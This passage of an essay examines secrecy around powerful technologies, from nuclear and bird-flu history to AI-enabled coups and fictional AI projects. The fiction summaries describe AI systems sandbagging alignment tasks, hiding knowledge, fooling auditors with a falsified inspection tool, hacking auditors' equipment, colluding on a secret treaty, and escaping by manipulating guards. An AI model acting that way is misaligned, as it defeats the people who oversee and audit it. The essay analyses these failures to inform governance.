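Forethought proposes different access rules for different capabilities. It would share AI for general strategy widely and give hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems. Employees and auditors would have access to AI that can do AI research. Military capabilities would stay within government, but several bodies would oversee them. Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups as a greater danger than AI-enabled bioterrorism because, he argues, many people want more power and very few want to kill everyone. He said he had not thought about the comparison in depth.

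The answer is persuasive for the first few additional holders. Going from one holder to several makes a coup much harder and doesn't have to give terrorists anything. But the holders have to be independent of one another. Five agencies whose directors all owe their jobs to the president would provide little more protection than one.

### Who would be in control afterwards?

Plotters might also lose control of their own AI. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, saw this risk as a reason for hope, because an executive who can train an AI to deceive everyone else should worry that it is deceiving him too. Even if he were 95 per cent sure of its loyalty, Filan argued, a 5 per cent chance of handing the world to a hostile AI should deter someone whose life is already comfortable.

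Davidson replied that the executive might have good reasons for confidence. He could have trained the AI to pass the auditors' tests while keeping more sophisticated tests for himself. Companies might also accept a similar risk whenever they release a powerful model, in which case the coup would add little risk. But Davidson conceded that a plotter would need to spread his AI through the army faster than his rivals spread theirs, and that someone who feared misalignment would hesitate.

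This fear would stop only a plotter who had it. Forethought thinks that if the AI only seemed loyal, the coup might succeed until the AI took power for itself. Secrecy would make a plotter more likely to trust a disloyal AI, because he could hardly ask outside experts to check his work.

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, roughly the same as his figure for AI taking over by itself, but he called the number "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop superintelligence and that their leaders would want somewhat more power. That left perhaps two doubtful steps: whether someone would attempt something as extreme as a secret loyalty, and whether it would work. If each has a 40 per cent chance, the chance of both is 16 per cent. While explaining this, he wondered whether his figure should be higher, since either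 a president or a company might try. The estimate is a personal judgement with no stated time limit, and lowering the chance of one of the two steps to 20 per cent would halve the result.

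## When secrecy is justified

The case for secrecy about transformative technologies rests mainly on examples like that of a virologist who finds out how to make a deadly virus more contagious. She may have a good reason to keep her methods secret. If she publishes them, a terrorist could copy them, and she could never take them back.

### Dangerous information

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom catalogues information hazards, such as the virologist's methods. He thinks that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, and he does not claim that such hazards usually outweigh the benefits of knowledge.

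Bostrom distinguishes several ways information can be dangerous. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all a capable person needs to work out the details. Merely showing that something is possible can have the same effect. After Hiroshima, any government that wanted an atomic bomb knew the effort could succeed.

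Information that is already public can still create an attention hazard. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and a well-publicised debate about a country's worst vulnerability shortens the search for an effective one.

These hazards call for different treatment. A journal can leave a recipe out of a paper and print the rest. An idea may fit into one sentence, so it is hard to contain, and other people will probably think of it anyway. Attention is even harder to manage, because visible secrecy attracts it. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He correctly guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to tell Stalin.

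### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. In this scenario, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers this and wants his colleagues to stop publishing. Few will listen unless he tells them why, but telling them would spread the secret. A government could ban nuclear physics, but it could not fully explain the ban in public, and the students it had expelled would speculate about the reason until some of them guessed it.

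Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless societies become far better at policing individuals and cooperating globally. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

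"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" offers only limited support for secrecy. Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure", since other people can rediscover what the censors hide. His more general remedies are intensive surveillance and strong global governance, and he says almost nothing in the paper about their drawbacks.

A rough calculation shows when secrecy is useful as a stopgap. Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon if they could. If ten million people had the means to build one, about ten would be willing, and at least one attack would be almost certain. Halving the number of people with the means would still leave the chance above 99 per cent, but cutting it to 100,000 would reduce it to about 10 per cent. Secrecy is therefore nearly useless against a weapon that anybody could make from household materials. It is much more useful when only a few specialists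 could follow the recipe, as with an engineered virus, and may then buy time to develop vaccines or other defences.

The economist Robin Hanson writes in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and he worries that extreme cases make bad policy. His doubts are a good reason to hesitate before putting everyone under surveillance, but they are a weaker objection to withholding a particular recipe, because that decision requires evidence only about that recipe.

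### The graphite measurement

Weart (1976) describes in *Scientists with a secret* how the real Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing. In the spring of 1939 he and his friends won support from leading physicists in the United States and Britain for withholding research on chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, and as in the unilateralist's curse, one group's refusal was enough to defeat the plan. The French doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and thought that private copies of papers would reach Germany anyway. They also feared losing credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. In April they published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons, enough to make a chain reaction seem a real possibility. According to Weart, this prompted officially supported research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps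 in the Soviet Union.

A year later Szilard had more success. The kind of nuclear reactor physicists had in mind needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was an obvious candidate because it was much easier to get than the main alternative, heavy water. In the spring of 1940 Herbert Anderson and Enrico Fermi at Columbia University measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few. Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, then asked him not to publish it, and he agreed.

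Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure for carbon's neutron absorption "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. They could have discovered their mistake from Fermi's figure.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute much of this account. They measure neutron absorption in millibarns, and a lower figure means a better moderator. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested the purest carbon that German industry made in large quantities. He calculated 7.5 millibarns for carbon itself, whereas Fermi had found 3.0 and the modern figure is about 3.15. Bothe was wrong about carbon, but he was right that his graphite was unsuitable.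 It contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Park and colleagues recalculate the graphite's absorption as 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the purest graphite in the first American reactor.

Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron within months, without Fermi's help. A German army review of February 1942 acknowledged the contamination but concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Germany was very short of coke, the raw material for graphite, while the Americans found an exceptionally pure supply in Pennsylvania. Park and colleagues add that Fermi's 1940 figure was nearly right "almost certainly by mistake". Fermi's colleagues got 4.9 when they repeated the measurement in 1942.

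If this is correct, publishing the figure would probably have made little difference. The Germans would have learned that carbon could work in principle, but they would still have lacked pure graphite. They might have started looking for some earlier, so keeping the figure secret may have had a small effect.

Even so, Pegram's decision was reasonable. He could not know in 1940 what German industry would be able to supply. Withholding one number did the public almost no harm, since no citizen needed it to judge what the government was doing, and publishing it could have helped Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb.

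### The bird flu papers

The harms and benefits were more evenly balanced in 2011, when two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists commonly use ferrets to study how influenza spreads among people. Until then, they had not known whether H5N1 could spread through the air among mammals.

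The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, first recommended publishing both H5N1 papers without the details needed to replicate the work. Only selected scientists would receive the full versions, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. The board wanted to warn the world that H5N1 could cause a pandemic without revealing how to make a virus that would.

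In February 2012 a World Health Organization panel supported full publication, according to MDedge. The American board met again in March to consider revised manuscripts, new data and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some further changes. The US health secretary agreed in April.

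The majority thought the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly deadly and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not help anyone do harm soon. They also thought the findings could help health officials spot dangerous strains, and that other countries might stop sharing data if the United States held back information they needed. The minority concluded from the same manuscript that Fouchier's airborne viruses seemed as dangerous as the original strain. They doubted the benefits would come quickly, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly contagious flu virus before it spread.

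The two sides largely shared the principle that scientists should publish unless the danger is serious. They disagreed mostly about how dangerous the virus was, a factual question that a general theory of information hazards could not have settled.

The board's first plan also needed a secure way to send sensitive results to the people who could use them, and the board said a workable system was still urgently needed. Without one, it had to either publish the methods or withhold them from health officials too. The board also said oversight should begin before an experiment starts, because by the time a manuscript is ready, someone already has the dangerous knowledge.

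The board met in private but published its votes and the reasons on both sides, so outsiders could criticise its judgement without seeing the classified briefing. This is close to Thompson's standard for democratic secrecy.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

A later group of scientists had to decide whether to publicise a danger that did not exist yet. In December 2024, 38 of them warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right glove. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and it could spread among people, animals and plants with few natural enemies. The scientists thought it would be at least ten years before anyone could build one, and they recommended against trying.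 They published a technical report of about 300 pages with the article.

The warning created an attention hazard, because any malicious biologist could learn from it that mirror bacteria might make an unusually terrible weapon. But scientists had long discussed mirror life, and some were already working towards it for innocent reasons. Kate Adamala, who co-wrote the warning, had been one of them and gave the work up. The others could hardly be expected to abandon a promising field without hearing why.

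This was Szilard's dilemma again, and explaining the danger was probably the better choice, because nobody yet knew how to make the organism and funders and governments had years to act. If a competent student could have made it within a few months, the same article would have been much harder to defend.

### Would openness make rivals race?

Another reason AI companies often give for secrecy is that openness would help their competitors. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), explains why this might be bad for everyone. If all developers share their algorithms and code, more of them will be close to the frontier. Suppose a new system needs six months of safety work after it is otherwise finished. A company that is a year ahead can do this work and keep its lead, but one that is a month ahead would lose it. The same is true if the safe version runs a hundred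 times slower than the unsafe one. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will skip the precautions.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had made a similar argument in a 2016 email to his fellow founders, quoted in Willison (2024). He worried about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes far more capable in a very short time. If safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, he argued, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he favoured sharing everything because it helped with recruitment.

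Bostrom's paper identifies the weakness in this plan. A main attraction of openness is that it stops a small group from keeping the benefits of AI for itself, and a company that intends to close its research when openness matters most has not committed to preventing that. Sutskever's worry about safety may well have been sincere, but the email stayed private until 2024, so researchers attracted by the openness could not weigh his reasoning for themselves.

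Daniel Kokotajlo used to accept the racing argument too. He expected openness to produce an intense race, which someone would win by neglecting safety or by using AI aggressively to seize power. In his essay for the AI Futures Project, he says he now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever a company announces, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening even if the American public does not. He had also believed that the best protection was for good people to win the race, but he now expects that even they would be tempted to abuse so much power. He had thought of openness as a single scale with the release of model weights at one end, which left out compromises like the one he now recommends.

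His point about spies applies more to China than to other American companies, which probably can't spy as well as a government can. If a company published its internal test results, its domestic rivals would learn which lines of research were succeeding and could use the news to raise money. If it also gave thousands of outsiders access to its models, a rival might train its own models on their answers. People who favour disclosure reply that investors and others in the industry already know most of this, and that the public would learn the most. The dispute depends largely on how much disclosure would speed up rivals, and neither side has good evidence about that. A rival's speed also matters less if everyone can see whether it is cutting corners.

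Secrecy can make a race worse. Many Manhattan Project scientists joined because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. Yet in February 1942 the German army decided its uranium research would not help to win the war soon, and it handed the work to a civilian ministry. The Americans moved to full-scale production of a bomb later that year. Even if Germany had announced that its army had lost interest, the Americans would have been foolish to believe it. Openness can ease a race only if rivals can check what they are told.

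Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, warned President Truman in a September 1945 letter that "a secret race on atomic bombs can lead to a very unhappy world". *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014) reproduces part of the letter. Bush considered the real secret to be the details of building the bomb, not the underlying science. He argued that the United States could not hide the science from the Soviet Union without also hiding it from most American scientists.

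### How temporary secrecy became permanent

American nuclear secrecy began with physicists censoring themselves, without government involvement. In June 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded scientific journals to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee withheld the sensitive ones, and Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates so that the authors would get credit.

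Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data* (2021) describes how civilian officials, and then the Army, gradually took over this system. In his interview with Grace, Wellerstein says that the people who set up the early controls considered them temporary, and that even the military planners expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war.

Nuclear secrecy lasted because Congress wrote it into law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category called "Restricted Data", which includes information about the design of nuclear weapons. Most government information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it, but under the Act this information is secret from the moment it exists, no matter who thought of it, until the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The government used this law in 1979 when it tried to stop *The Progressive* from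 publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

Officials also withheld information from their overseers. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, had a legal right to know how many the country had. George Marshall, the Secretary of Defense, nevertheless refused its request for the number, according to *To the Grave* in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. There was a reason to keep the number from the public, since it would have interested the Soviet Union. But it would not have shown anyone how to build a weapon, and Congress could hardly judge whether the country needed more weapons without knowing how many it had.

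### Secrecy as a pretext

Secrecy can outlast the conditions that justified it. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the American bomb programme injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients, apparently without telling them what it was. At first the government had a strong military reason to hide anything about plutonium. The discoverers of plutonium had written a journal paper on their findings, but the details weren't published until after the war, according to the review journal Inference.

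By April 1947 plutonium was public knowledge. That month an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb programme, ordered staff not to release documents about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to mark them "secret". He did not suggest in his memorandum that the documents would help an enemy. The agency was using classification rules that had protected a weapon to protect itself from its own patients. The memorandum was also secret, so the public did not learn of the order until the 1990s.

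Most excessive secrecy has less sinister causes. Officials may lose their careers for releasing something dangerous but are unlikely to suffer for classifying a document needlessly, so cautious officials err toward secrecy. In 1997 a government commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded that the United States classified far too much. It described secrecy as a form of government regulation whose rules the public mostly cannot see. It also argued that excessive secrecy endangers the secrets that matter, because people stop respecting a label that is overused. The commission wanted Congress to set the basic rules in law, since most classification rested on presidential orders. The problem persisted, and in 2016 the classification system cost taxpayers almost $17 billion.

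Bostrom acknowledges that restrictions on information have often served special interests. *Information Hazards* quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that access to deeper secrets brings higher status and is many insiders' main source of power. Such people may sincerely believe that publication would endanger the country. That is a reason to have someone else decide, preferably someone whose status or employer would not suffer from disclosure. The decision should also come up for review, because even a sound judgement about plutonium in 1944 was out of date by 1947.

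### What may stay hidden

Of the five things a group can hide about a technology, the technical recipe is by far the easiest to justify keeping secret. A terrorist could use the methods in a virology paper, and a careless company could use a rival's training code or model weights, but the public can usually judge a project without them. Timing also matters. Bostrom thinks AI developers could share their science and code while advanced AI is still far away and stop as it approaches, though they would then lose the benefits of a binding promise to keep sharing.

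Hiding a project's existence makes sense when revealing it would show rivals that something is possible or worth trying. This was a serious consideration for the Manhattan Project during the war. The same concern is a poor reason to hide an AI project, because every major developer already knows that the others are trying to build more powerful systems.

Information about capabilities is the hardest to classify. News of a breakthrough may encourage competitors, but legislators and the public can't prepare for an AI system if they don't know what it can do. Bostrom also finds that disclosing capabilities has mixed effects. The racing argument might justify withholding some results from competitors for a while, but it doesn't justify withholding them from a regulator that can keep them confidential.

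The dangers of recipes and racing don't usually justify hiding risks. Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it does not reveal too much else, and he also wants developers to share what they know about the dangers. He suggests that outsiders may help more with safety than with performance, because a developer soon finds out if its AI can't do a task but can wrongly believe for a long time that the AI is safe. The exception is a danger like Bostrom's imaginary glass-and-battery bomb, where nobody could describe the risk without revealing how to build the weapon.

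People may speak less freely when discussing a decision if they expect the public to read every word. Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets American interest rates, which found that members voiced less dissent after it began publishing detailed transcripts. This is a fair argument for keeping a discussion private for some years. It doesn't apply to the justification for the final decision, which officials can write separately and publish straight away, as the biosecurity board did with the bird flu papers.

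## Secret AI projects in fiction

Writers imagined secret projects to build powerful machines long before anyone could attempt one. Their characters defend secrecy for familiar reasons, such as a rival who is close behind or a public that might panic. These plots are not evidence of how a real project would turn out. But each author must decide who knows about the project, what justifies the secrecy, what breaks it and what follows, and their answers differ.

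### Two Cold War films

In Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a machine that will automatically wipe out life on Earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons. The machine is supposed to deter attacks, but the Americans don't know about it, because the Soviet premier likes surprises and plans to announce it the following Monday. Dr. Strangelove tells the Soviet ambassador that a deterrent is pointless if nobody knows about it. Before the announcement, a mad American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union, under an emergency plan that does not need the president's approval. Only he knows the recall code. One of his officers works it out, but a bomber with a damaged radio never hears the recall, drops its bomb and sets off the machine.

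In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American president tells the world about the government's new computer only when it is too late for anyone to object. Charles Forbin, a scientist, has already built the machine, Colossus, to control the country's nuclear weapons and sealed it inside a mountain so that nobody can tamper with it. Colossus soon detects a secret Soviet counterpart and demands to communicate with it. When the two governments cut the connection, the machines launch missiles until it is restored. Forbin and his colleagues now have to keep secrets from Colossus. They try to disable the missiles under cover of routine maintenance, but Colossus notices and retaliates.

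The project goes wrong because a few people make an irreversible choice before anyone else can question it. Forbin wants to make war less likely, and nobody in his government is plotting to seize power.

### The people who know about Agent-2

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a much more detailed story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company. The story begins in mid-2025 and splits into two endings in October 2027. They wrote it as a forecast and say they do not endorse many of the choices in either ending. Kokotajlo published his essay against training AGI in secret the same month as *AI 2027*, and the story follows the process he feared step by step.

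OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and uses its own AI to speed up its research. In January 2027, its safety team finds that a new model, Agent-2, might be able to copy itself onto other computers and survive there if it escaped. OpenBrain gives such dangers as its reason for not releasing the model, but it also wants to keep Agent-2 for its own research. Safety researchers had long worried that people would struggle to keep up with what was happening if a company automated AI research internally, and OpenBrain uses the same danger as a reason not to inform the public.

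Only 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 government officials, a group called the silo in the story, know everything that Agent-2 can do. Of the staff, 140 work on making the AI more capable and only ten on alignment, the problem of giving it the goals its developers intend. The officials come from the White House, the Departments of Defense and Energy, and two agencies that deal with AI safety and cybersecurity. The silo includes no legislators or judges. OpenBrain briefs the executive branch because that branch is almost the only body that could still stop the company and might find out anyway. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that Congress and the courts would be too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed to intervene.

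Several Chinese spies have also infiltrated the project, and in February 2027 China steals Agent-2's weights. OpenBrain keeps its secret from Congress better than from a foreign rival, as happened with the atomic bomb.

### Shutting people out

By May 2027 OpenBrain has a stronger model, Agent-3, and its contract with the Department of Defense requires everyone who works on its models to get a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one quickly, but the company sidelines or fires some foreigners, some people with suspect political views, and employees who sympathise with the AI safety movement. It fears that the safety sympathisers might become whistleblowers. OpenBrain can manage without these employees because AI now does so much of the work. One spy survives the purge and keeps sending research secrets to Beijing until the government wiretaps employees in August. The company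 has lost some of the people most likely to question its plans, and the remaining staff are more likely to share a blind spot because they are more alike.

OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deploying them, but it defined deployment to mean only external deployment. Because the company uses Agent-3 internally and has no plans to release it, it can avoid telling the British government about the model without breaking the agreement. This is one of the easiest failures in the story to prevent, because the agreement could have covered internal deployment too. Even then, the institute would have needed some way to learn that a new model existed.

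The public learns part of what is happening. In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3. Outside evaluators get the model a week before its release, and one of them retrains it on public data about biological weapons and finds that it gives amateurs alarmingly effective instructions. After the release, it is probably a shallow secret, in Pozen's terms, that OpenBrain has something better than it sells, but Agent-4, which the company is using by September, is a deep secret. People are still arguing about what Agent-3-mini can't do when Agent-4 is already better than any human at AI research.

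OpenBrain and the White House justify the secrecy by citing the race with China. The theft is a good reason to guard the weights and training methods. It is a much weaker reason to hide the models' capabilities and risks from Congress and allied governments, because until August the Chinese government knows more about both than most American legislators do.

The White House is also motivated by AI's unpopularity. In July, 25 per cent of the public approve of OpenBrain and 60 per cent disapprove. The administration believes it will lose to China if it slows down, so it continues AI development and offers the public job training and unemployment insurance.

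### The memo

Agent-4 is misaligned. It cares about succeeding at tasks and advancing AI research, and it treats most of the rules in its model specification as annoying constraints. It plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself.

The safety researchers find two signs of this. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as though Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to do them badly. Tools that monitor the model's internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to. Either sign could be a false alarm, but together they worry the researchers enough to circulate a memo. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 until it understands the problem. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, the leading Chinese project,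 is only two months behind.

In October, somebody leaks the memo to *The New York Times*, and the public hears about Agent-4 for the first time. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and researchers. Allied governments learn that the United States has been placating them with obsolete models, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. In the story, the outside world learns of the danger because one person breaks the rules, even though OpenBrain had tried to remove anyone likely to do so.

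The leak also comes late. OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. If Congress took two months to hold hearings, each copy would do more than eight years' worth of human thinking in that time. Congress might therefore have little left to decide, even after an inquiry that was quick by Washington's standards.

### The Oversight Committee

The White House responds to the leak by amending its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee that includes company leaders and several government employees. It considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest. It then tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control but that the government has now established the needed oversight.

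The concerned researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4, arguing that the whole project depends on a system that may be working against it. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that stopping would give up America's lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

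The committee is a real improvement by Bovens's definition of accountability. It can question researchers on both sides and stop the project. But it also manages the project, and the company's leaders sit on it, so some of the people who owe an explanation also judge whether that explanation is good enough. The committee is based on a contract, not a law, and its members do not have to defend their vote to Congress or the public.

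The story splits at this vote. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, a difference of two members' votes. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the slowdown decision partly to the members' own fears and partly to immense public pressure. The leak therefore matters a great deal in that ending, though it happens in both. The public can influence the committee but has no vote on it and no way to appeal its decision.

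### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little and changes its specification. The warning signs go away, but the underlying problem remains. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 is very good at office politics. It knows what evidence would make the committee stop the project and makes sure none appears. It also builds a tool for inspecting AI systems that works correctly in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

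The committee is easy to persuade because it decided months ago that things were probably fine. China, which is now further behind and also worried about misalignment, offers large concessions for a pause. Most Americans want their government to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees.

By the end of 2027, humans have probably lost their last chance to control their future, though hardly anyone realises it. OpenBrain does not release Agent-5 to the public until 2028, after a safety case shows that it would refuse malicious requests. The safety case is accurate, but it covers only misuse by people, not the AI's own goals. Life improves quickly for a while. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty that secretly serves their own interests, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological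 weapons.

In this ending, the public gets more information and eventually access to the model. By then neither helps, because the people and institutions that might have acted on the information depend on Agent-5 for advice.

### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise and reduces groupthink. They question separate copies of Agent-4 that can't communicate, and catch them telling contradictory lies. Agent-4 turns out to have largely worked out how AI systems function internally, and was hiding the knowledge so that it could use it to make Agent-5 loyal to itself. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer models whose reasoning people can read. Bringing in outside researchers succeeds in this ending, and is close to the remedy in Kokotajlo's essay, though on a far smaller scale.

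In the same ending, political power becomes much more concentrated. The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their computing power to it. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. The heads of the other companies join the Oversight Committee, which now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president.

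Some committee members fantasise about taking over the world. To protect themselves from one another, the members agree that nobody may change the AI's specification without the whole committee's approval, and that every member may read the others' conversations with the AI. These rules are sensible and make the members unusually transparent to one another, but they give outsiders none of the same protection.

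During the 2028 presidential election, most voters want AI development to stop, and every candidate promises both to stay safe and to win the race with China. The committee's members disagree about whether candidates should get campaign advice from the committee's AI. They decide to give both main parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because somebody might expose them if they didn't. In May the government releases a superhuman AI that it has secretly instructed to improve public feeling about AI.

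The vice-president is running for president, and voters at town halls ask him who controls the AIs. He mentions a committee of experts but gives no details. His opponent demands that Congress control them, and he answers that Congress would be too slow. Most of the public accepts this, and he wins easily. The election is fairly honest in the narrow sense that neither party gets a much better AI. But a body that voters know little about holds the real power, and the AI they talk to has secret orders to reassure them.

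In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues say the committee must eventually give up its power or use it to end democracy, and they think either is plausible. A member who favoured democracy might alert Congress. If the committee were divided, Congress could act, because the AIs would not all be on one side. A larger group is also more likely to include people who care about outsiders. But the contest would probably have ended in 2028, two years before the story does, without the public being able to tell who had won.

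Both endings therefore leave the public without a say over the main decision. In the race ending, no human has a say for long. In the slowdown ending, people live well and can vote, but their votes count only if the committee allows it.

### A chief executive takes over

The slowdown ending stops short of a dictatorship because several powerful people watch one another. In AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (October 2025), Alex Kastner imagines what might happen if one of them acted first. He keeps the same company and models but changes a central assumption, so that developers now know how to give an AI the goals they want but still find it difficult to check what goals it has. He admits that this combination is awkward, since it is hard to be sure of instilling a goal that you cannot detect.

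OpenBrain's chief executive founded the company hoping to cure cancer, fix the climate and perhaps end death. In July 2027 he fears that the government will soon panic and seize the company, destroy it with regulation or misuse its AI. He wants to keep the government out, both because he wants the best future for humanity and because he likes being in charge.

He can't train a secret loyalty into the company's models himself, and he doesn't dare ask his engineers to do it. Instead, he uses a private copy of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no record of their conversations. It tells him it could do the work if he turned off some of the monitoring and gave it access to more of the company's systems. In August he tells a few submissive employees that he is secretly investigating insider threats, and they give him the permissions he still lacks. The excuse is believable because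 the company has just discovered Chinese spies. Fear of spies has also stopped teams from talking to one another, so nobody works out what he is doing.

The story's most useful idea is that rules a company adopts to keep secrets from a foreign government can also help its chief executive keep secrets from his colleagues.

Agent-4 now appears to follow its specification but really serves him. When the government sets up its Oversight Committee later in 2027, he loses his special access and becomes one of several members, but this no longer matters. When other members consider seizing power for themselves, Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks.

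In 2028 the government merges the rival American projects into OpenBrain. The rivals' chief executives distrust OpenBrain's chief executive and insist on using their own AIs to audit Agent-5, which by then has inherited the loyalty to him. Agent-5 recognises the tests, alters its own workings to fool them and hacks the auditors' equipment, so the audits find nothing. The rivals are still suspicious, but they are also envious, and that is how they sound to everyone else. OpenBrain's chief executive is safer than he was before the audits because he can point to the clean result.

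Nothing breaks the secrecy. Agent-5 promotes favourable stories about him on social media and quietly sabotages his opponents. One of his allies wins the presidency and appoints him as an adviser, and he gradually replaces the other advisers with people loyal to him. Eventually he governs like a Japanese shogun, while the president holds the title but has no power. Agent-5 lets the public discover this slowly, first as a joke and then as an accepted fact.

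Nathan Reeves, the project director in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, gets his power in much the same way. Kastner drew heavily on that report, so the resemblance does not make either story more likely. In both stories, the decisive act happens where few people would notice it, and inspectors who arrive later must examine systems that may already be deceiving them.

The AI Futures Project ends the story by recommending early transparency about what happens inside AI companies, and monitoring that nobody can switch off, covering all employees including the chief executive. It also recommends that companies apply the model specification to the AI they use internally, so that nobody has a private copy that obeys every order. In the story, the government creates a committee that looks at the right company, but only after the important decision has been made. A committee created a few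 months earlier, with the power to examine how the company used its own AI, might have stopped the chief executive.

### Secret groups that mean well

The physicist Max Tegmark opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story in which a secret group succeeds and the world seems better for it. The group, called the Omega Team, works inside a technology company, and the company's chief executive chose the members partly for their idealism. They are about to finish Prometheus, an AI that is especially good at designing better AI, but their colleagues think they are harmless dreamers who are decades from building general AI.

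The Omegas keep their project secret because they believe that governments would shut it down or steal its code, and that somebody less idealistic would otherwise build such an AI first. Tegmark compares them to the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project.

Prometheus first earns money by doing small online jobs. It then makes films and designs new products, which the Omegas sell through a network of companies that hides where everything comes from. The Omegas keep Prometheus disconnected from the internet. They decide against selling computer games it has written, because a game might contain hidden code that would let Prometheus escape. With their profits they build a trusted news business and use it to spread political ideas they favour. Conflict declines and people grow richer, while national governments lose power. By the end the Omegas in effect run the planet, and nobody has exposed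 them.

The Omegas treat other people much as Sidgwick's enlightened few would. They may be right that their policies make people happier, but those people believe they are choosing freely among news sources and politicians when one group secretly backs many of them. The story also barely tests the Omegas' good character. Their chief executive selected them, and no outsider can remove them if he chose badly or if power changes them. Later in the book, Tegmark imagines versions in which Prometheus escapes, for example by manipulating one of its guards, so he does not suggest that the Omegas' good intentions would protect them from their own AI.

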